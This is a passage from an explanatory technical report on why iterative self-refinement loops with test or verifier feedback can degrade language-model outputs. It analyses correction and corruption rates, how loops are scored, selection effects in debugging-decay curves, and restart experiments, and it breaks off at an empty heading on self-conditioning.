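# Why long self-refinement loops with environmental feedback often make model outputs worse

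## What a self-refinement loop is and what it means for one to get worse

A self-refinement loop is a procedure in which a language model writes a draft, then repeatedly receives feedback on it and revises it. The draft can be a computer program, a proof, a paragraph or the answer to a question. A round is one pass through the loop, from feedback on the current draft to the revision. Environmental feedback is feedback from outside the model, such as test results, error messages or a measured score. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, do much of their work in such loops, writing code, running the tests, reading the failures and editing the code.

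People run such loops because they expect more rounds to give better drafts. Early rounds often improve the draft, but later rounds tend to help less and less, and in some loops later drafts are worse than earlier ones.

### One program, three rounds

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or `None` if there isn't one. Four tests check it: `[3, 1, 2]` should give 2, `[5, 5, 4]` should give 4, `[8, 8, 8, 1]` should give 1, and `[7]` should give `None`.

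The model's first draft, `sorted(numbers)[-2]`, sorts the list and takes the second item from the end. It passes only the first test. It returns wrong answers for lists with repeated values and crashes on the one-item list.

In round 1 the test runner reports these three failures, and the model changes the code to `sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`, which removes duplicates before sorting. Now three tests pass and only `[7]` still crashes.

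In round 2, the report contains only that crash. The model rewrites the function to return `None` for any list of fewer than two items, but it also goes back to sorting the raw list. The new version fixes the crash but loses the fix for repeated values, and two tests pass.

In round 3 the report lists the two new failures. The model puts the duplicate removal back and keeps the check. All four tests pass and the loop stops. (The function still crashes on `[5, 5]`, which has two items but only one distinct value. No test covers that case.)

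The four drafts passed one, three, two and four tests. If the loop had stopped after two rounds of refinement, it would have returned the third draft, which was worse than the second.

### The notation, and why the model reads its own earlier work

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write the loop in a compact form. Let $x$ be the task and $y_t$ the draft after $t$ rounds, so that $y_0$ is the first draft. Let $v_t$ be the feedback on $y_t$, and $h_t$ the history, meaning the earlier drafts and the earlier feedback. Then

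$$y_{t+1} \sim \pi_m(\,\cdot \mid x, h_t, y_t, v_t).$$

$\pi_m$ is the probability distribution that model $m$ assigns over all possible next drafts, given those four things, and $\sim$ means that the next draft is sampled at random from this distribution. The same model, given the same four things, can therefore write a good revision on one run and a bad one on another. In round 2 of the example, $y_1$ is the version that removes duplicates, $v_1$ is the crash report, and $h_1$ contains the first draft and its three failures.

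A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so any earlier information it uses must be in its context, which is all the text it reads when it produces its next output. A surrounding program assembles that text. *The Agentic Loop* (Ross, 2026), a guide for people who build such programs, explains that the program appends each reply to a stored chat history so that the conversation can continue. In round 3, the model reads both the task description and its own failed first draft because the program included both in the context.

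Contexts grow fast under this arrangement. Eisele (2026), in *More Context, More Cost?*, describes a coding agent that makes twenty requests. The first has 10,000 input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and each later request has 10,000 more than the one before. The twentieth request has 200,000 input tokens, and all twenty together have 2.1 million.

The designer chooses how much history to keep. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) appends every earlier draft and all feedback to the prompt so that the model can learn from past mistakes and avoid repeating them. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) usually keeps only one to three short written lessons from earlier attempts. Many coding agents now also run inside a second, outer loop, in which a program checks whether the work is finished when the agent stops. If it isn't, the program may continue the same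 session or start a fresh one with a modified context (Ronacher, *The Coming Loop*, 2026). In the notation, continuing the session keeps $h_t$, while starting a fresh one cuts or replaces it.

The choice affects how the loop behaves. Jiang and colleagues took loops that had begun to repeat an earlier draft and deleted $h_t$, leaving the task, the current draft and the feedback unchanged. In their main experiment, both models stopped repeating far more often on the next round.

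### Where the feedback comes from

A self-refinement loop needs feedback to guide its revisions. When Madaan and colleagues removed all feedback, the model tended to repeat the same output or make unrelated changes.

The easiest source of feedback to obtain is the model itself. The program asks the model to criticise its draft and then revise it. This works even where no test exists, and it can work well. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model must write a database query for customers who have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query joins the two conditions with OR. The model explains what the query returns, notices that this doesn't match the question, and changes OR to AND. But no single order has both statuses, so the new query returns an empty table. The model finds this mistake when it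 explains the query again, and its next query correctly intersects two separate lists of customers.

Self-refinement is limited because a model often fails to notice its own errors. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), ChatGPT's criticism of its own maths answers amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and refinement raised its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

Feedback from a tool or a test, by contrast, records what happened when the draft was run or checked, such as the expected and actual values for a failed test, a compiler's error message, or a simulator's log. The amount of detail varies widely. Chen and colleagues tried feedback ranging from a single sentence saying the code is wrong to full unit-test results. They also tried what they call execution traces, which look like tool output, but the model writes them without running anything, so they belong with self-criticism.

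The third source is a numerical score, such as a running time or the share of tests passed. A score ranks drafts but doesn't show what to change, so Shinn and colleagues have a model turn the score, or a plain pass or fail, into a written lesson before the next attempt.

### History: three papers from 2023

Self-Refine, Reflexion and Self-Debugging all appeared in March and April 2023 and set the pattern for later work, though the models they used are now long out of date. Self-Refine used one model as writer, critic and reviser for up to four rounds, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. Reflexion let an agent retry tasks in a text-based household simulator, where it completed 130 of 134. Self-Debugging improved accuracy by up to 12% on programming tasks that came with unit tests. But Self-Refine also noted that quality may not rise steadily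 when a revision improves one aspect of a draft and harms another. Reflexion reported that, without the tests, GPT-4 with reflection solved 52% of 50 hard Rust programming problems, against 60% for GPT-4 with no loop. Its explanation is that the agent could not tell when a program was already right, so it kept making harmful edits.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that almost every new system for revising outputs bases its criticism on an external signal. They rank sources of criticism, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top and the model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They use the word "verifier" only for checks that come with a guarantee. This report uses it more broadly, for any procedure that checks whether a draft meets the stated requirements, including an ordinary set of tests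 that may be incomplete.

### Four ways to score a loop

Whether a loop gets worse depends on what one counts. Researchers use at least four scores, and two of them cannot go down.

The last-draft score is the quality of $y_t$, the draft after round $t$. It matters when a loop returns its latest draft, as the basic Self-Refine algorithm does. In the example, successive drafts score 1, 3, 2 and 4 out of four tests.

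The first-success score is the share of tasks on which at least one draft so far has met every requirement. Jiang and colleagues write $J_t = 1$ if draft $y_t$ meets them all and $J_t = 0$ if not, and define the capture time

$$T_{\text{cap}} = \min\{\,0 \le t \le T : J_t = 1\,\},$$

where $T$ is the largest number of rounds the loop may use. A task counts as solved if it has a capture time within that budget. Nothing that happens afterwards can remove it from the count.

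The best-draft score is the quality of the best draft up to round $t$, which is $\max_{s \le t} q(y_s)$ for some measure of quality $q$. In the example it runs 1, 3, 3, 4. On all-or-nothing tasks it coincides with first success; the two differ only where a draft can be partly right. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), which concerns the translation of ordinary statements into formal logic, reports this kind of score. It evaluates the version the loop has kept after each step, and the rate at which a theorem prover accepts that version never falls. (Whether keeping the best draft is a good remedy is a separate question, for a later section.)

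Finally, the gain from each round is the change in the last-draft score. Across a set of tasks, it equals the number that turn from wrong to right minus the number that turn from right to wrong. The probabilities of those two events are the correction rate and the corruption rate, which the next section builds on. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tracks both kinds of change, calling them recovery and regression. Some authors count only recoveries. For example, *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) fits the contribution of each debugging attempt $t$ with the curve $E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$ and reports that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. The curve describes shrinking gains, but it stays above zero for every $t$, so it cannot represent a round that does net harm.

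The invented table below follows ten tasks through five rounds. A tick means that the draft at that point is right.

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| 4 | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 6 | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
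| 7 | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Last-draft score | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| First-success score | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Newly right, newly wrong | | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Gain from the round | | +3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The two rows score the same sixty drafts in different ways. If a task counts as solved once any of its drafts is right, the number of solved tasks rises from three to eight and then levels off. If only the last draft of each task counts, the loop ends with three right answers, as many as it had before the first round.

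The table assumes that the loop keeps revising drafts that are already correct. If the loop ran a complete and correct set of tests and stopped when they all passed, each row would keep its first tick through the remaining rounds, and the two scores would be equal. A decline with environmental feedback must therefore have another cause. Drafts that have not yet passed can get worse, as in round 2 of the example. The loop may have a score to raise but no passing score at which to stop. The tests may not cover everything that matters, or the verifier may reject a correct draft.

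*FormalRx* (2026) gives figures for that last case. Its loop translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a verifier called LeanScorer, the first round gained no problems and lost five. The paper attributes this to verifier errors that sent correct translations back for needless revision. With the FormalRx verifier, the net gains over three rounds were 2, 4 and 1, although each round still lost two problems. The share of drafts that compiled rose from 51.4% to above 95% with either verifier, so that measure alone would have made the loop look clearly successful in both cases.

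### Why so many published curves only rise

Many of the curves papers use to show progress over rounds are first-success curves. Jiang and colleagues plot one for each of 19 models, which had up to eight revisions to meet exact requirements such as a set number of words. Final success, averaged over three types of task, ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) has a cumulative curve that rises from about 62% to 70% to 75% and flattens near 79% by the fifth attempt. In *EvidenT* (2026), where the task is to repair software packages that fail to build, the success rate with GPT-5-mini rises from 28.77% to 43.38% to 53.88% as the iteration limit increases from one to three. Curves of this kind can level off but cannot fall, even if later drafts are worse than earlier ones.

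A rise in the share of tasks with at least one success is weak evidence that revising helps. A model that ignored all feedback and wrote a fresh draft each time, each with a 30% chance of being right, would have at least one success on 30%, 51%, 66% and 76% of tasks after one, two, three and four tries, which is also a curve that rises and flattens.

*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap best because it reports both sorts of number for the same runs. Le and colleagues gave eight models, none of them among the leading models of 2026, 440 faulty programs from a programming contest site and up to ten rounds of hints. Llama 3.3 70B had repaired 27.7% of the programs before any hint and 85.9% by the end, and the share never fell between rounds. Yet about 28% of its revisions lowered the share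 of hidden tests that the program passed. For DeepSeek V3.2, the best of the eight, the figure was about 9%. On one program that they plot in full, Gemma 3 27B made substantial progress and then dropped to passing 0% of the tests.

Some papers report scores that can fall between rounds, and these do not always fall by much. *TableSeek* (2026), which describes a system that searches collections of tables for evidence, gives Qwen3-30B's hit rate after each of seven rounds as 0.301, 0.330, 0.340, 0.364, 0.383, 0.378 and 0.392. The rate dips slightly once and ends at its highest value. This is stronger evidence of steady improvement than a similar first-success curve, because a decline would have been visible.

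Even a score that can fall will mislead if the set of tasks changes between iterations. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) follows loops that repair configuration files for computer infrastructure, and counts the security checks that the repairs break. The running total, averaged across files, rises to 0.68 by the third iteration, dips to 0.64 at the fourth and reaches 0.94 at the fifth. No single file's total can fall, but the average dips because the files with the most broken checks tended to leave the loop by the third iteration, and later averages cover only the remaining files.

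## Repairs, new errors and why gains shrink with each round

Whether a round of revision helps depends on the correction rate $c$, the corruption rate $g$ and how many drafts are already right. In round 4 of the invented ten-task table, one of the four wrong drafts became right and two of the six right drafts became wrong, so $c$ was 0.25 and $g$ was about 0.33.

These two rates are enough to explain how a loop's output quality can settle below its starting level, even if the model revises no worse in round ten than in round one.

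### Where two fixed rates lead

Let $p_t$ be the share of tasks with a right draft after $t$ rounds. After the next round, the right drafts are those that were right and survived the revision, plus those that were wrong and that the revision repaired:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-g) + (1-p_t)c.$$

Suppose a model has 80 right answers out of 100, with $c = 0.20$ and $g = 0.10$. In the first round it repairs 4 of its 20 wrong answers and breaks 8 of its 80 right ones, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Over the next three rounds it falls to 0.73, 0.71 and 0.70. Accuracy drops even though the model is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

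Each round costs less than the one before, because there are fewer right answers to break and more wrong ones to repair. The fall ends at the accuracy $p^*$ where the two flows are equal:

$$c(1-p^*) = g\,p^*, \qquad p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Here $p^*$ is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. At that level the model still repairs and breaks about 6.7 answers per hundred in every round, so the score stands still while the answers behind it keep changing. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the recursion gives the whole path:

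$$p_t = p^* + (1-c-g)^t\,(p_0 - p^*).$$

The distance to $p^*$ shrinks by the factor $1-c-g$ each round, which is 0.7 in the example. The starting accuracy has no effect on where the loop ends. A model that started at 0.50 with the same two rates would reach 0.55, 0.59 and 0.61 in its first three rounds and approach the same 0.67.

A first-success curve would not show the decline. In the example, the share of questions with at least one right answer so far rises from 0.80 to 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90 over the three rounds in which the last-draft score falls to 0.71.

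### Why good first drafts are harder to improve

A round raises accuracy only if $c(1-p) > gp$, or equivalently $c/g > p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy before the round, $c$ is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and $g$ is the share of right answers it breaks. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the required ratio rises steeply with accuracy. The correction rate has to be more than 3 times the corruption rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a model that repaired every wrong answer would still become less accurate if it broke more than one in 19 of its right answers.

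In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for 11 models, all now old. They asked each model every question twice and compared its two answers. The table gives some of their results, as percentages, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The last column is $p^*$, calculated from the measured rates.

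| Model and test | Before | After | $c$ | $g$ | $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 81.3 | 84.0 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 88 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 82.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, GSM8K | 95.7 | 95.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3 | 82.3 | 49.6 | 11.6 | 81 |

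On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo broke a smaller share of its right answers than Llama 3 8B did, but it lost accuracy while Llama gained seven percentage points. Most of this difference comes from the models' starting accuracy. If GPT-4 Turbo had broken right answers and fixed wrong ones at Llama's rates, its accuracy would have fallen further, to about 89%.

GPT-4 Turbo also repaired a smaller share of its wrong answers. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found the same pattern in another comparison, where the weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and the stronger one 16.7%. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer errors, but ones that are harder to fix. If so, revising a strong model's answers puts more right answers at risk and is less likely to fix the wrong ones.

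Across the 11 models and three tests in Yang and colleagues' main table, however, accuracy rose in 24 of 33 cases, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. Most of the changes were small.

The wording of the request matters a good deal. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that urged Llama 3 8B to look for errors, its correction rate on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its corruption rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. By the recursion, these changes turn the seven-point gain into a loss of about two points. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered the corruption rate to 6.5%, but also lowered the correction rate to 32.9%. Prompting rarely improved both rates. Fine-tuning did, using examples that paired a right or wrong first answer with the right final one.

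### History: correction without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early result of this kind. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems on the first try, but only 183 after one round of reviewing its own answers.

Reitich works out limits on how many answers changed in each direction, which those totals don't show. Only nine answers were wrong initially, and the net loss was eight, so GPT-4 must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers and repaired between 0 and 9 wrong ones. The corruption rate was therefore between about 4% and 9%, while the correction rate could have been anything from zero to 100%.

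Huang and colleagues also ran a version that checked each answer against the correct one and left it alone if it was already right. GPT-4's number of correct answers then rose from 191 to 195. Since this version could not make a right answer wrong, it must have repaired exactly four of the nine wrong answers.

A year later, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no earlier work in which models improved their answers on general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to write themselves. Correction worked well with reliable external feedback. It also worked after large-scale fine-tuning and on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those with answers the model can check in separate parts.

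The problem is smaller in newer models but still present. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, measured the same two rates on GSM8K, harder maths problems and multi-step reasoning questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points from self-correction, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026.

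Liu and Meng report that a corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that kept their accuracy from those that lost it. The break-even rule gives a similar limit, 0.53%, for a model that starts at 95% accuracy and has a correction rate of 10%. On harder tasks, where the first answers are worse, a loop could tolerate much more corruption.

Liu and Meng also tested a prompt that makes the model verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower the score by at most two points per round, so if that rate and the 6.2-point loss come from the same runs, the loss built up over several rounds. The gain was small because the prompt did little to correct wrong answers. Liu and Meng think raising the correction rate probably takes training.

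### What a reliable verifier changes

The decline in the worked example depends on the loop revising right drafts along with wrong ones. Suppose that a verifier checks every draft and ends the loop as soon as a draft is right. The model then never touches a right draft, so $g = 0$ and the path becomes

$$p_t = 1 - (1-c)^t(1-p_0).$$

With $c = 0.20$ and a starting accuracy of 0.80, accuracy rises to 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90 over the first three rounds and tends to 1. These are the first-success figures above.

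*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this formula and tested it by ending Llama 3 8B's revisions at its first right answer. Accuracy followed the formula, rising past the unaided loop's ceiling towards 100%. The correction rate counts lucky new attempts as well as real repairs, so this result is weaker evidence of the model's skill than it may seem. On a four-option question, random guessing would also reach 100% in time if something stopped it at the right option.

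In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried to make improvement in each round depend on more than luck. In their method, the model writes its reasoning in separate steps. If a verifier rejects the answer, the model looks for the first wrong step, the program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. With a perfect verifier, accuracy across eight models was 20–40% higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Part of that gain came from writing in separate steps, before any correction. The same procedure also helped with ordinary, unstructured reasoning, but less. When the models had to judge their own answers, the gain was smaller, and Samanta and colleagues found that existing self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed.

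A real verifier can accept wrong drafts, which leaves their errors in place, or reject correct ones, which exposes them to revision. If it rejects one in ten correct drafts and the model breaks one in ten of those, the corruption rate in the example drops from 0.10 to 0.01, and the first round raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.83. With a worse verifier, revision can still break more drafts than it fixes, as happened with LeanScorer in *FormalRx*.

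A verifier that accepts wrong drafts ends the loop too soon. Suppose it accepts one wrong draft in ten and never rejects a right one. The probability $W$ that a wrong draft eventually becomes right then satisfies

$$W = 0.9\,(0.2 + 0.8W),$$

because the verifier has to reject the draft (0.9), after which the model either repairs it (0.2) or is back where it started (0.8). This gives $W \approx 0.64$, and the loop ends at an accuracy of 0.93 instead of 1. It doesn't decline, but about 7% of the tasks end with a wrong draft that has passed.

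Models are still weak verifiers of their own answers, at least among smaller recent models. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested this on 86 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, with eight attempts per problem. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right solution on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%. Choosing among finished solutions differs from deciding whether to revise one, but both require the model to recognise a right answer.

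### How well the two rates predict real loops

For a single round, the recursion is simple bookkeeping, since the numbers of repairs and breakages give the exact change in accuracy. It makes a prediction only when rates measured in one setting are applied to another, such as a later round or new tasks.

Yang and colleagues measured $c$ and $g$ in one round, used them to predict accuracy over repeated rounds, and compared the predictions with five rounds of actual revision. They used eight models and eight datasets (though not every combination), and the predictions were close to the measured accuracy. They also planted right and wrong first answers so that Llama 3 8B started at accuracies from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points, and it always ended at the same accuracy. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a lower level, as the formula predicts when $c/(c+g)$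 is below the starting accuracy.

This is good evidence for the general shape, but the five-round curves are a weaker test than they seem. The rates in the table above imply that Llama 3 8B can gain 13 points on GSM8K. Seven of those points come in the first round, and the rates were calculated from that round, so only the remaining six test the prediction.

The set-up also favoured the theory. In each round the model received only its latest answer, so no history accumulated that could change the rates. In *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, an earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, each revision likewise depends on the question, the previous answer and a fixed prompt. Most coding agents keep far more history. When Jiang and colleagues deleted only the history, the models behaved differently on the next round, which could not happen if the chance of success depended only on whether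 the current draft was right. Yang and colleagues leave loops with external feedback to future work, so their close fit does not automatically carry over to such loops.

Reitich looked for cases where the assumption of fixed rates fails and found several. The main experiments use small open models, and in many of them one model revises with another's help, so these aren't strictly self-refinement loops. The same questions about the rates apply to both setups.

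One problem is that rates measured on one mix of tasks can predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich had the model Mistral solve arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, first alone and then after being shown a worked solution by Llama 3.2. Rates averaged over all five levels predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 percentage points when the new set had the same mix of levels. When the new set contained only one level, the average prediction error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

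Another is what the model reads. Reitich took 357 Python programs that Llama 3.2 had written and that passed their tests, and asked Llama to revise them. It broke 28. When the request also included material on the same task written by Mistral, it broke 100. The programs, the tests and the core instruction were identical, so the extra text alone took the corruption rate from 8% to 28%. In a loop that keeps its history, the text changes every round. (Whether the model's own past errors push the rates in the wrong direction is the subject of the next section.)

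The recursion also treats all correct drafts as equivalent, and likewise all incorrect ones. Reitich tested this assumption on a two-step chain in which Mistral revised its answers with Llama's help, and Qwen 2.5 then checked and fixed the results. If only the correctness of the intermediate answer matters, multiplying the transition probabilities of the two steps should give the same result as measuring the whole chain directly. The two results were close on average, but one probability was off by 0.13 for one group of tasks.

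Programs probably fit this assumption less well than short answers do. A program that fails one test out of twenty and one that doesn't compile are both wrong, but the first is probably closer to being right. The two-rate model is most useful for finding out whether a round does net harm and roughly where a loop is heading. Forecasting a coding agent's results ten rounds ahead would require rates measured in later rounds as well as the first.

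### The Debugging Decay Index

Loops that stop on success don't lose finished work, but each round seems to accomplish less. Adnan and Kuhn's Debugging Decay Index measures this most directly, using the curve $E(t) = E_0e^{-\lambda t}$.

They gave 18 models the 164 Python problems of HumanEval, with six attempts at each: a first draft and up to five rounds of debugging. The quantity that decays comes from Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*. If $N_i$ problems are still unsolved before attempt $i$ and the model solves $S_i$ of them, the effect of that attempt is

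$$I_i = \frac{S_i}{N_i}.$$

Dividing by $N_i$ makes the measure fairer to late attempts, which have fewer problems left to solve. The index fits the exponential curve to these values and reports four things: the share of problems the model solves at the first attempt ($E_0$), the decay rate ($\lambda$), how well the curve fits, and how many attempts it takes for effectiveness to fall by a chosen percentage $\theta$. The last of these is

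$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{100}{100-\theta},$$

rounded up to a whole attempt. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda$ is 1.11, so each attempt is about a third as effective as the one before, and the index puts an 80% loss at two attempts. For Codestral 22B, $\lambda$ is 0.34 and the same loss takes five.

All 18 models are far behind the leading models of late 2026, and several date from 2023. The index could not be calculated for the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it solved 154 problems at the first attempt and the other ten within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve. The fit was poor for three more models, including GPT-4, which had only 16 problems left after its first draft, and good or excellent for the remaining 14. But a curve with two adjustable parameters will often fit six or fewer points well, especially when, as here, attempts that solved nothing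 are left out.

Gains have also flattened in other debugging systems. Adnan and Kuhn cite LDB, in which attempts six to twenty added only 2.4% in total.

### Easy tasks leave first

The curve would fall even if the model's debugging ability stayed constant, because the tasks that remain are not a representative sample of the original tasks. A falling curve therefore does not necessarily mean that the model gets worse at debugging as the loop goes on.

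This example starts with 100 unsolved tasks. Half are easy, and each of these has a 0.6 probability of being fixed in each round. The other half are hard, and each has a probability of 0.05. These probabilities never change, and a task leaves the loop once it is solved. The table shows the expected numbers.

| Round | Easy tasks left at start | Hard tasks left at start | Solved in the round | Share of remaining tasks solved |
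|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 32.5 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 47.5 | 14.4 | 21% |
| 3 | 8 | 45.1 | 7.1 | 13% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 42.9 | 4.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 40.7 | 2.8 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 38.7 | 2.2 | 6% |

The share is falling toward 5%, the rate for hard tasks, because the easy tasks are gone. No task has become harder, and the model has lost no skill. An exponential curve that drops by about a third each round passes within two percentage points of all six values, which would be an excellent fit by the standard Adnan and Kuhn use.

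The size of the effect depends on how much the tasks differ. Let $\bar c_t$ be the average chance of success among the tasks still in the loop at round $t$, and $\mathrm{Var}_t(c)$ the variance of that chance across them. Then

$$\bar c_{t+1} = \bar c_t - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(c)}{1-\bar c_t}.$$

The share stays flat if every task has the same chance, since the variance is then zero, and falls if the chances differ. In the first round of the example the variance is 0.0756, so the average drops by 0.0756/0.675, or about 0.11, from 0.325 to 0.213. The index divides by the number of unsolved problems, which corrects for how many are left but not for their being harder on average.

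Real benchmarks contain tasks of very different difficulty. Adnan and colleagues found that GPT-4 had almost stopped improving by its third attempt, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B kept improving until the fifth. They think stronger models fix what they can early on, "leaving fewer tractable problems for later iterations". Their system kept only the most recent attempt in the context, so a growing history cannot explain the decay they saw.

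The selection effect can also distort comparisons between models. Adnan and Kuhn compare Microsoft's Phi-4 with a version trained for reasoning. Debugging raised the reasoning version's success rate from 59.1% to 81.1% and the ordinary version's from 83.5% to 93.3%. They conclude that the reasoning version is better at sustained debugging because it improved more than twice as much, but it had far more failures to fix. It repaired 36 of the 67 problems it first failed (54%), while the ordinary version repaired 16 of 27 (59%). Some of the 67 may also have been easy, since Adnan and Kuhn suspect that the reasoning version started low partly because its output was hard to parse.

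We would expect gains to shrink even if a model revised equally well in every round, so shrinking gains alone are not evidence of degradation. To show that something is getting worse, an experiment has to hold the tasks fixed and change something else.

### What happened when models started again

Adnan and Kuhn ran one experiment that comes close to this. They repeated the test with nine of the models, still allowing six attempts in total, but at a set point they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. They tried two restart points for each model, the points at which it had lost 50% and 80% of its effectiveness according to the index.

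| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
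| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

Codestral and Devstral each did worse by one problem out of 164 with the earlier restart, and better with the later one. Llama's gain was 16 problems and DeepSeek's was 13. Adnan and Kuhn give one figure per condition without a measure of spread, but Adnan and colleagues ran a similar loop three times on the same benchmark and got standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. A difference of one problem is well within that kind of noise, while Llama's and DeepSeek's gains are well outside it.

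Selection alone can't explain the larger gains. Restarting doesn't make the remaining problems easier, and if a fresh draft had the same chance of success as another revision, the timing of the restart would make no difference. For Llama, DeepSeek and some of the others, restarting worked better than continuing, so something about continuing was holding these models back. Because the restart removed the failed draft, the error messages and the record of earlier attempts all at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them was responsible.

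## How a record of past errors makes the next error more likely

Adnan and Kuhn's restarts removed, among other things, the record of the model's earlier mistakes. Such a record can by itself make further mistakes more likely. A model whose chance of error never changes is a useful baseline for judging the size of this effect.

### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose a task takes $t$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and it never repairs an error. The whole task then succeeds with probability $p^t$. Setting $p^t = s$ and taking logarithms gives the length that the model completes with probability $s$:

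$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that length rises to about 693 steps. When the accuracy per step, $p$, is close to 1, this length, $H_{0.5}$, is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so a model with a tenth of the error rate has the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and points out that accuracy gains that look small on short tests can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

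*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and one step can affect the next. In its model, each step may introduce an error, and the agent may then recover or the error may turn into a failure. Whether the agent survives a long run depends mainly on the recovery rate.

Self-conditioning is the rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors. It cannot change $p^t$, the probability of completing $t$ steps without an error, because the context contains no errors before the first one, and after the first one the task has already failed. Self-conditioning matters when the model can still complete the task after an error, as in a refinement loop.

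### Do error rates rise along the way?

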